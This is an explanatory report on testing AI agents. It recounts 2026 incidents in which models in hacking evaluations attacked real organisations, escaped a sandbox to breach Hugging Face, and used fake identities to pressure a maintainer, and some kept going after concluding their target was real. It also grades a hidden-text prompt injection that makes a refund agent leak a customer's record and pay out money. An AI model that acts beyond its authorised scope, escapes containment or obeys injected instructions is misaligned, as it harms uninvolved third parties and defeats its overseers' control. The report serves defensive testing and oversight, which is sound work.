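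Developers often switch safeguards off when they test how well a model can hack. OpenAI does so to estimate a model's maximum capability, since a filter that blocks an attack also hides whether the model could have carried it out. But the safeguards may also stop the model from doing damage outside the test. Without them, the test environment has to contain the model, and in 2026 several failed to.

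### Tests run by Irregular

These tests were mostly capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. The security firm Irregular runs such tests for several large AI developers.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests in Irregular's environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that led to such access. The instructions in each run told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The models ran without the usual filters and monitoring.

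The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In every run, its written reasoning eventually identified the company as real, but it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Early on, it reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation.
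- An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The open connection was an operational failure, but it does not fully explain Opus 4.7's behaviour. Anthropic says the model assumed the real company was part of the exercise, but describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. Anthropic also cautions that three isolated incidents cannot show that newer models behave better.

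Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began the review. It later found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems. That case came to light only in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic plans to monitor test transcripts more closely and check its vendors more strictly.

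Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how a real company became a target. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name for the exercise, and their background check missed a little-known real domain with the same name. The models' instructions included the correct internal addresses, and most runs stayed inside the simulation. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a reviewer who reads 100 random transcripts has about a 1% chance of seeing one. Software that looks for suspicious behaviour does not help much, because a model in a hacking test behaves suspiciously throughout. An alarm on any connection to an address outside the test would be much simpler.

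Irregular disabled the test and added safeguards. It plans to recheck its scenarios before each run, since someone may register a matching domain at any time. It traces the problem to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported in August that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations in Irregular's tests. The tests ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, that someone had left open. Meta said that its case involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack, according to Republic World's *Google Gemini hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*.

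Google's Gemini model accessed the systems of three companies in May, and Irregular told Google in late July, but the case did not become public until September. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Google informed the companies and federal authorities but went public only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google argued that it did not need to disclose the case because the model had done no damage and had stopped after detecting the mistake. It also said it had worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process. But disclosure can help other test owners even when nobody suffers damage. Anthropic, for example, began its review because OpenAI had disclosed a different incident two days earlier.

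### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

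In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

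The agents did not break out of the sandbox, but the rules for using the internet were too loose. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but did not explain what they were allowed to do on the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also suggested that the exercise had no legitimate solution. AISI does not think this fully explains why agents went out of bounds, because they also did so in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

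The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. Nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself, so AISI noticed the activity through its general security monitoring. It then stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI is now adding finer network controls, checks that each exercise is solvable, and live monitoring that can block actions. It will also require a justification each time a test needs internet access.

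Based on the numbers, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. This is not a reliable estimate of how often it would do so, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. To keep runs independent, testers have to remove everything earlier runs left behind, both inside and outside the test environment. For the refund agent, they should keep case notes between emails in the same attack and clear them before the next attack.

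### The attack on Hugging Face

While OpenAI was running a difficult hacking test called ExploitGym, the agents escaped an environment that was meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. The environment's only opening was an internal service for installing software. The agents exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, mainly to find solutions to their tasks.

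OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents on the internet without permission. But the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not see the significance of messages the agents had sent each other. They fixed the immediate problems, and the tests resumed. The attack on Hugging Face began a few days later, and OpenAI did not detect it until 19 July. By then, Hugging Face had reported an intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

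OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI tuned the monitoring it used in its review with the incident in mind. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for every test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It is also isolating its sandboxes more strictly and has set clearer rules for who can stop a test or approve a restart.

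The choice of tasks also contributed to the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible. ZwillGen's technique of blocking an agent's expected route deliberately creates the same kind of pressure, so testers should use it on the refund agent only in a contained copy.

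### A checklist for test owners

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several of these incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice recommends sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and that formal guidance will eventually replace it. SC Magazine UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents* adds that organisations should analyse the threats to an agent's prompts and tools and should not rely only on its built-in safeguards. The advice is for agents in general but applies especially well to tests that switch those safeguards off.

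Irregular argues that some tests need internet access because real attackers use it. This may be true of hacking tests, although testers can often download the necessary tools beforehand. The refund agent needs only its model, a test mailbox and a test payment account. Before anyone attacks it, the retailer should go through five points:

- Block all network access by default and allow only the connections on a written list. Someone should then try to reach other addresses from inside the test copy, because both Anthropic and Irregular had failed to notice an open connection. The allowed services need checking as well, since OpenAI's only opening was an approved one.
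- Verify the scope before every run. The retailer should confirm that it controls every name, address and account in the test, and that the test passwords work nowhere else. If the agent's instructions mention the test, they should state what is out of bounds.
- Supervise the test while it runs. A person should be on duty, but agents can act faster than people can review, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* notes. Software should therefore block any payment or message to an address outside the list and alert her.
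- Agree on a stop procedure. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to shut agents down immediately. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. For a check on the live refund agent, that is too slow. At one 500-dollar refund a minute, the retailer would lose 15,000 dollars in that time, so the person on duty should stop the agent first and investigate afterwards. A different person should approve the restart.
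- Decide in advance who will notify outsiders, and how quickly. Anthropic told the affected organisations three days after it had identified the incidents, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything. If the test agent emails a real customer or uses a real card, the retailer should tell the people affected the same day, even if it does not yet know the cause.

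## How the independence of testers is established

Suppose the retailer's head of customer service hires the three testers. She has promised the board that the refund agent will go live in November, she approves the testers' invoice, and she reads their report before anyone else. The testers may be honest, but a certifier can't tell an accurate report from one they softened to keep her business.

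Security testing has had this problem for decades, and AI adds two more. Testers now use AI to write and judge attacks, and that AI may have the same blind spots as the agent. Testers also rely on logs that the retailer or its suppliers may be able to change.

### Who controls the testers

The retailer could let someone who gains nothing from an early release, such as the head of internal audit, appoint the testers. The retailer will usually still pay them, but a fee it owes whatever the report says threatens their independence less than the hope of future work. A firm that charges 40,000 dollars for each quarterly test earns 160,000 dollars a year from the retailer and could lose all of it after one harsh report. A multi-year contract that the retailer can't cancel because of a finding reduces that pressure until renewal approaches.

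Whoever instructs the testers influences what they can find. If the retailer tells them not to test the delivery notes, they may miss an attack through the notes even if their report is accurate about everything else. The report should therefore state who excluded the notes and why.

A retailer that can dismiss its testers can also hire several firms and show the certifier only the most favourable report. Suppose each firm has a 30% chance of missing a serious weakness in the case notes, independently of the others. With three firms, the retailer has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7^3) of getting at least one report that omits the weakness. The certifier can prevent this selective reporting by requiring notice of every engagement before it starts and a copy of every report, including unfinished ones.

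Testers need the right to send their complete report directly to the certifier, and to correct the retailer publicly if it misquotes them. They rarely need to publish a weakness that hasn't been fixed, and doing so would help attackers.

Finally, a firm that also sells advice may end up testing its own work. To make its finding clear, the firm has to explain to the retailer that the refund tool pays without checking for an order. But if the firm then designs the missing check and tests it a month later, it has a reason to overlook its own mistakes.

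### What the standards require

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* covers penetration testing in control CA-8. An optional addition, CA-8(1), calls for an independent tester or team with no "perceived or actual conflicts of interest" in the development, operation or management of the target. Because perceived conflicts count, the head of customer service's arrangement would fail even if she never changed the report.

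Under CA-8(1), NIST allows internal penetration tests without an outside firm and leaves the level of independence to a risk assessment. CA-7(1), a related control on monitoring, is stricter. Under it, assessors may not share or create a conflicting interest with the organisation, assess their own work, act as the organisation's managers or employees, or advocate for it. Read literally, this rules out the retailer's own staff. A retailer that claims to follow NIST should say which of the two controls it means.

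ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, prohibits a certification body from designing or maintaining the products it certifies and from offering its clients consultancy. The body may still explain its requirements and findings. The people who decide on a certificate must be different from those who did the evaluation.

ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) points out that the standard regulates the impartiality of these bodies but does not address whether auditors use the same AI components as the systems they audit, or whether anyone could have altered the evidence.

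### AIUC's conflicting roles

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser considers the incentives these roles create the most important question about the scheme. He compares it to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

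Zeltser also criticises letting customers choose their auditor, because auditors then compete for repeat business. He notes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. The auditors also depend on AIUC, so one that considered AIUC's tests too weak would have to criticise the company that decides whether it may continue auditing. ISO/IEC 42001 partly avoids this problem because outside bodies accredit its certifiers.

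AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, since AIUC itself would bear losses on certified agents. The argument has some force. An ordinary testing firm risks only its reputation, while an insurer that had to repay every fraudulent refund would want to know, before selling the policy, how easily a hidden line of text can trigger one.

Its force depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), citing unnamed media reports, says that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. By its account, AIUC designs and prices the policies, a licensed partner pays the claims, and AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on low losses. Mindgard names Beazley as one such partner. Mindgard sells AI security testing and is not a neutral source, but its account fits ElevenLabs' statement, reported in Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*,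 that "leading insurers" were behind its policy.

If Mindgard is right, a million-dollar claim against the refund agent would cost the insurer a million dollars and AIUC some commission. A run of such claims could end the partnership, so AIUC would have a reason to be careful, but a much weaker one than its founders suggest. The incentive is also delayed, because AIUC collects its fees before any claims arrive. It doesn't apply to certified companies that never buy the insurance, or to harm that leads to no claim, such as an unnoticed leak of customer addresses.

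AIUC could support its reply with figures on how many applicants it has turned away and whether certified agents cause fewer losses than comparable uncertified ones. Buyers can also test an agent themselves by sending it a few hundred hostile emails, a check that investors in mortgage bonds had no equivalent of.

AIUC's help with closing gaps before certification is harder to defend. ISO/IEC 17065 would allow AIUC to tell the retailer that its refund tool lacks an order check, but designing the check would probably count as consultancy. AIUC's published steps don't make clear where its help stops. AIUC also favours separation in its own advice to financial institutions, recommending that people outside development and operation challenge the test plan and its thresholds for high-risk systems, and that an institution bring in outside assessors if it lacks independence itself. It says the institution,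 not the assessor, should decide on deployment. The retailer can therefore treat the certificate as one piece of evidence and still refuse to release the agent.

Ownership can create a conflict too. Fortune (2025) lists Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, among the investors in AIUC's first funding round, which raised 15 million dollars. If the refund agent runs on an Anthropic model, he has an interest in both the model's supplier and the agent's certifier. NIST's reference to perceived conflicts covers this kind of connection, so the certifier should disclose it to buyers, even though it is no evidence that he influences any test.

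### Three kinds of independence, graded from 0 to 3

An outside firm with no stake in a retailer could still judge the retailer's refund agent using the same model the agent runs on and logs that the retailer can edit. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade a tester's independence separately on control, shared AI components (which they call the substrate) and evidence.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What AI components the auditor shares with the agent | Who could alter the evidence |
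|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model version, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team with the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The provider or operator, but not the agent |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the tested company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools, at most a shared cloud | Nobody unnoticed once the system has recorded it |
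| 3 | A party other than the tested company appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No learned components; fixed checks that work without the company's help | Nobody unnoticed, even before the system records it |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that someone who wants an undeserved good report needs to undermine only one kind of independence. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator would therefore get a 0 if she used the agent's own model and accepted the agent's account of what it did.

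Suppose AIUC tests the refund agent at the retailer's expense and relies on ordinary logs from the agent's supplier. Control gets a 2 and evidence a 1. If AIUC doesn't say which models write and judge its attacks, shared components get at most a 1, because Ghanem and Al-Bander cap the grade when an auditor withholds this information. The overall grade is 1. The retailer could raise it only by improving both the evidence and the disclosure, which hiring a more expensive firm would not do.

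### When reviewers miss the same faults

Shared components can make two reviewers miss the same faults. Suppose reviewers A and B both look for faults in the refund agent. Let M_A be 1 if A misses a given fault and 0 if she finds it, and define M_B the same way. If A misses a share p_A of all faults, the average of M_A is p_A and its variance is p_A(1 − p_A).

The product of M_A and M_B is 1 only if both reviewers miss the fault, so its average is the probability that both miss. The covariance of M_A and M_B equals this probability minus p_A × p_B. Their correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. Solving for the probability gives:

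P(both miss) = p_A × p_B + ρ × √[p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B)]

If each reviewer misses 20% of faults, the probability that both miss a given fault is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Both miss 4% of faults at zero correlation and 12% at a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 1, both miss the same 20%, so the second reviewer finds nothing the first missed.

A related formula shows how little a larger panel helps. If n reviewers have the same miss rate and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of their verdicts is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Five reviewers correlated at 0.5 therefore count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent reviewers, and the retailer cannot raise that number above two by adding more reviewers with the same correlation.

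This formula measures the precision of an average, so it doesn't give the probability that all five reviewers miss a fault. That probability depends on why they miss it. Suppose about 11% of faults are invisible to every reviewer because their models share a weakness, and the reviewers' other misses are independent. Going from two reviewers to five then reduces the share they all miss only from 12% to 11%. If faults instead range gradually from easy to hard, five reviewers with the same miss rate and correlation might all miss only about 6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit this objection to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations. They recommend experiments with three or more reviewers, because comparing reviewers in pairs can't distinguish the two cases.

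There is some evidence that AI reviewers' verdicts are strongly correlated. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families whose verdicts counted as roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges rated generated text, so the figure may differ for agent tests. But it suggests that using models from several vendors adds less independence than the number of vendors implies.

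People can miss the same faults too. In an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

For the refund agent, the simplest remedy is the fixed rule that flags refunds without a matching order. Under the rubric, this rule shares no AI components with the agent, but it still shares a weakness if it reads a faulty copy of the same order data. Testers who need a model as the judge should use one from a different vendor. Independence matters mainly for the software that decides whether an attack succeeded. An attacker can benefit from using the agent's own model, because she can rehearse on it.

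### Evidence the retailer cannot change

If an employee deletes the record of the second 480-dollar refund before the testers download the log, even a fully independent auditor would report only one payment. NIST's control AU-9 addresses the general risk of log tampering. Its optional additions include storing logs on a physically separate system, writing them to media that nobody can overwrite, and requiring two people to approve a deletion.

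Ghanem and Al-Bander's grade 2 requires signed records and an outside witness. The agent's system signs each tool call and adds it to a log, and the witness regularly receives a short code calculated from the whole log. If someone later changes an entry, the log no longer matches the code. These measures don't stop the supplier from inventing a record before it enters the log. Grade 3 addresses that by running the agent on hardware that can prove which software it ran, although a flaw in the hardware would invalidate the proof.

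The retailer can get much of the benefit more cheaply by having the company that runs the test payment account send its own record of every refund directly to the testers. Neither the agent nor the head of customer service can change that record.

A genuine record can still be incomplete. If the retailer's log keeps only the first 10,000 characters of each email, it will omit any attacker's instruction further down. One company that applied Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme to its own verification service had to exclude 82 of 3,413 web addresses because it might have read them only partly. Ghanem and Al-Bander now want each important record to show whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it leaves out. They report this separately from the grade because better protection against tampering can't restore missing text.

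### Why the 5.9% figure is not a measurement

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent reveals only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. In the audit they model, a second agent from the same model family examines the first, and an internal team reports what the second agent finds. The 5.9% follows from values the paper assumes, not from observing a real audit.

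The paper assumes that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of these misses have a cause both agents share. The second agent therefore catches only about 9.9% of the faults the first one missed. The paper also assumes that the internal team reports 60% of what the second agent catches, so about 5.9% of the faults the first agent missed are caught and reported (0.6 × 9.9%). With other plausible values for the proportion of misses with a shared cause and for the reporting rate, this figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%.

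The calculation also leaves out anything the human auditors would find by testing the agent themselves, so it doesn't measure what an internal red team would find. For two of the paper's four types of fault, such as an operator who rewrites the log, the result is zero. This doesn't depend on the 90% or the 60%, but it does assume that ordinary logs preserve no trace of such faults.

The comparisons between types of audit are more useful than the percentages. In the model's worst case, an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family finds 8.9% of faults, even with tamper-evident records. An internal team with different software and well-protected records finds 51.6%, or 30.6% under a less generous assumption about its software. These figures all depend on the paper's assumptions, but they give the retailer a reason to ask about software and records before it spends its whole budget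 on an outside firm.

They also show a problem with counting only the lowest grade. The internal team gets a 1 overall because it gets a 1 for control. An outside firm with a 2 in every column surfaces 45.8% in the main calculation but gets the higher grade. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge such reversals and want auditors to publish all three grades, with the overall grade only as a summary. Their model also doesn't count false alarms, so an auditor who flagged every refund as fraudulent would appear to perform very well. They recommend reporting a false-alarm rate wherever someone has measured it.

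According to the paper's conflict-of-interest statement, readers should keep in mind that its authors may have an interest in the assurance market. Their proposed minimum grades for different risk levels are placeholders until someone plants known faults in real agents and counts how many each kind of auditor finds.

### Whether the testers are competent

An independent tester who has never attacked an AI agent won't find much. In July 2026, CREST, an industry body that accredits penetration-testing firms, added an AI module whose name could mislead buyers. According to *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026), the module assesses whether a firm uses AI responsibly in its own work and does not certify that the firm can attack an AI agent.

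The module is still relevant, because testers who paste the retailer's customer data into a chatbot are a risk themselves. In a CREST report from March, 69% of providers said they had built AI into their daily services. The module is optional, and CREST had accredited nobody under it at launch. Unlike a voluntary pledge, the accreditation falls under CREST's complaints and disciplinary procedures, as Poireault reports, so a client can complain to CREST.

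AIUC-1 accreditation covers auditors, whose main job is to examine documents and controls. Accreditation can be provisional, as Sensiba's was during its witness audit, so the retailer should ask what accreditation status its auditor held on the day of the audit.

Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, argues in a Fortune article (*Schellman CEO*, 2026) that technical evaluators understand attacks and model behaviour, while assurance professionals know how to evaluate controls and evidence, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess a whole AI system. This argument suits Schellman's interests as an audit firm, but it also applies to the refund agent. Someone who can write a successful hidden instruction may not notice that nobody reviews refunds below 500 dollars.

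A tester's past results are better evidence of skill at attacking agents than an accreditation is. The retailer can ask for anonymised reports on comparable agents and check whether the testers triggered unauthorised tool calls or only rude replies. DORA sets stricter rules for how financial firms choose testers, but those rules don't apply to the retailer.

### New laws and the White House accord

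Article 55 of the EU AI Act lets suppliers of the most powerful models use their own staff for adversarial testing. Suppliers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators test such models in addition to their own tests. External evaluation is not required if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the supplier looked early for qualified evaluators and found none.

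California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). CIO Dive describes it as creating a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Under the 2025 version of the bill, according to the California Legislature, an auditor could have no financial interest in the company under audit other than its fee. It could not audit a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months or take a job there in the 12 months afterwards, and it had to keep its documentation for ten years. It could disclose confidential information in response to an official inquiry by a regulator, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

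These restrictions cover employment and ownership but not repeat business, so a firm could depend on the retailer for most of its income and still comply. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) also describes the standards as applying to audits under state laws, so a voluntary certificate for the refund agent might fall outside them. Checking that an auditor is on the registry is therefore a useful first step, but a buyer should also look up the requirements in the enacted version.

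The other law, SB 813, covers organisations that assess AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a release from the senator who wrote the law, calls it a framework for independent, third-party assessments. Gizmodo emphasises that it creates a commission to write voluntary safety standards, and reports that the AI industry approved of both laws. Companies have an obvious interest in rules that let them choose their own assessors, though the industry's support doesn't make the laws weak.

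That choice is the main target of AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The essay criticises proposals under which governments license private verifiers but developers select and pay them. They include the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, which would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has already created a pilot with up to five approved verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability. (The essay counts SB 813 among the bills that failed, although Governor Newsom signed it.)

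Instead of these schemes, AI Frontiers recommends mandatory liability insurance, because insurers would then risk their own capital on their assessments. This argument supports the similar reply from AIUC's founders only if the company that does the assessment also pays the claims. If AIUC's partner pays them, the partner has the stronger incentive to assess the risk accurately and should appoint the testers. An insurer competing for customers might still accept a superficial test, so this arrangement would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it.

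The White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits some of the largest AI companies to internal controls and outside auditors or evaluators. Desai objects that it doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both claim to comply after very different assessments. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of the assessors' work.

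Fortune notes that Desai's firm, Schellman, sells the services she writes about, and stricter requirements would benefit established firms like it. She also praises the combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1, a standard that Schellman audits against. Her objection is still valid, because nobody can check a promise of independence that doesn't define independence. She warns, against her firm's interest, that costly assessments could exclude smaller developers.

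### Evidence a buyer can ask for

A company that wants to buy the refund agent, or to rely on its certificate, can ask for the following:

- **The contract with the testers.** It should show who appointed them, what they earn, who can dismiss them and whether the fee depends on the result. The seller can black out the price if it states what share of the testers' income it provides.
- **A list of all other business between the parties over the past two years.** This includes advice, software, insurance, investments and staff who moved from one to the other.
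- **The names of the people who ran the attacks, and their employer.** Accounts of AIUC-1 differ on this. Zeltser assigns the technical tests to AIUC, while Mindgard assigns responsibility for them to the auditor.
- **The scope as first agreed, with every later change.** Zeltser recommends checking that it names the agent, tools, model versions and data flows. Each exclusion should have a reason and the name of the person who asked for it.
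- **A signed statement that lists every test of this version,** including tests that the seller stopped early or whose report it never used.
- **The models that wrote and judged the attacks,** with their vendors and versions, and the share of verdicts that a person or a fixed rule confirmed.
- **The origin of the logs.** The buyer should learn who could have edited them, whether they are complete, and whether a payment provider or another outsider holds a separate copy.
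- **The testers' record with similar agents.** Two anonymised reports and the result of a planted-weakness test would tell a buyer more than a logo.
- **The complete report, sent by the testers themselves.** If the seller refuses for security reasons, the testers can confirm in writing that its summary omits no serious finding.

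## Grading the severity of a finding

Suppose a tester sends the refund agent a complaint about a late parcel, with an instruction hidden in white text. The agent replies with another customer's name, home address and order history, which it can access because the lookup tool in this version can still open any customer's record. It also refunds 480 dollars that the retailer does not owe. In the same two weeks, the testers have recorded thirty other findings, including a rude reply and an invented delivery date. They now have to grade the severity of each one.

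A grade has to combine five things: the harm, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects, what access and skill the attacker needs, and how far the agent's permissions let the harm spread. In this case, the retailer may recover the 480 dollars, but it cannot undo the disclosure of an address to a stranger. Each email exposes one customer, but the attacker can send one for every name he knows. He needs only an email account and the idea of hiding text, and the lookup tool can access the whole customer base.

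### CVSS, metric by metric

Security teams usually grade flaws in ordinary software with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is maintained by FIRST, an American non-profit that supports security incident teams. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) specifies version 4.0, which dates from November 2023. The grader chooses a value for each of eleven base metrics, and a calculator converts these values into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10 critical.

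Five metrics describe how the attack works, and the other six describe its impact. Each impact metric can be high, low or none, as the security company Sophos explains.

| Metric | What the grader asks | The hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | From how far away can the attacker strike? | Network: from anywhere, by email |
| Attack complexity | Must he get round built-in security measures? | Low: nothing removes hidden text |
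| Attack requirements | Does success depend on special conditions, such as timing? | None |
| Privileges required | What access must he already have? | None |
| User interaction | Must anyone else take part? | None: the agent reads the email unprompted |
| Confidentiality | Can he read what he should not? | High: he chooses whose record he gets |
| Integrity | Can he change what he should not? | High: he makes the system pay him |
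| Availability | Can he stop the system from working? | None |
| The same three impacts on other systems | Does the harm spread? | None |

The last row depends on what the grader counts as the vulnerable system. In the table, this is the whole agentic system, including the customer records and the refund tool. A grader who counts only the model would record the same harm as an impact on other systems and might get a different score. The testers should therefore state what they counted as the vulnerable system.

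Together, the choices form a vector, a short string that lists the value of every metric. OWASP has published scores for two vectors that differ only in the privileges required. The score is 9.3 (critical) if the attacker needs no privileges and 8.7 (high) if the attacker needs low privileges. Both vectors match the table's other choices, except that they assume a high impact on availability. The refund agent keeps working, so these scores are upper limits for it. The retailer can get the exact score by entering its own values in the calculator of the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which supports version 4.0 according to NVD's *CVSS v4.0 Official Support*.

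Graders could also disagree about this metric for the refund agent if the attacker first opened a customer account and bought a pair of socks so that the refund tool would find an order. One grader might count the account as a low privilege, while another might say that the attack requires no privileges because anyone can open an account in a minute. FIRST's guidance generally supports the second grader where attackers can give themselves the access as part of the attack. Adopting the first grader's view could lower the finding from critical to high, although the attacker would steal the same record and money.

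The base score reflects a reasonable worst case, and two further groups of metrics adjust it. Threat metrics lower the score if nobody has exploited the flaw and no working example is public. Environmental metrics account for the user's own defences and how important the system is to that user. The score's label should show which groups were used, such as CVSS-B for base metrics alone or CVSS-BTE for all three. Rapid7 (2023), a security vendor, warns against using the base score alone to assess risk.

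A fourth group, the supplemental metrics, never changes the score. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) lists safety and recovery among them. A grader can therefore record that the leaked address can't be taken back, but the finding will score the same as one the retailer could reverse in five minutes.

### What AIVSS adds for agents

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March as a joint publication with AIUC-1 and other projects, in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. OWASP also maps AIVSS to AIUC-1, so a company seeking an AIUC-1 certificate may well encounter AIVSS scores.

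OWASP reasons that the same flaw does more damage in an agent than in an ordinary tool. If a flaw in a reporting tool lets someone read a database, they get data, but an agent with the same flaw might also work out which data is valuable and email it to a competitor. OWASP measures this added severity with ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | What a score of 1 means | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
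| Autonomy | Acts in live systems without human approval | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 0.5 |
| Language | Ordinary language directly drives its actions | 1 |
| Context | Acts on many signals from its surroundings | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | May act very differently on the same input | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Remembers across sessions | 1 |
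| Identity | Can take on other roles or permissions | 0 |
| Multiple agents | Works in a complex group of agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can change its own tools or code | 0 |

The refund agent's factors add up to 5.5, but some of the scores are debatable. For example, the agent has few tools, which suggests a score of 0.5, but one of them gives it access to every customer record.

The formula is:

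AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (F / 10) × T] × M

F is the sum of the factors. The middle term adds part of the difference between the CVSS score and 10. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working example exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M reduces the score for existing defences and is 1 if they are weak or absent.

A CVSS score of 9.3 is 0.7 below the maximum of 10. The agent's properties add 0.7 × 0.55 × 0.97, or about 0.37, which brings the score to 9.7 after rounding. A CVSS score of 8.7 becomes 9.4 by the same calculation. Both results are critical, so the dispute about the socks no longer affects the severity rating. The uncertainty about availability also matters little, because the finding stays critical unless its CVSS score is below 7.8.

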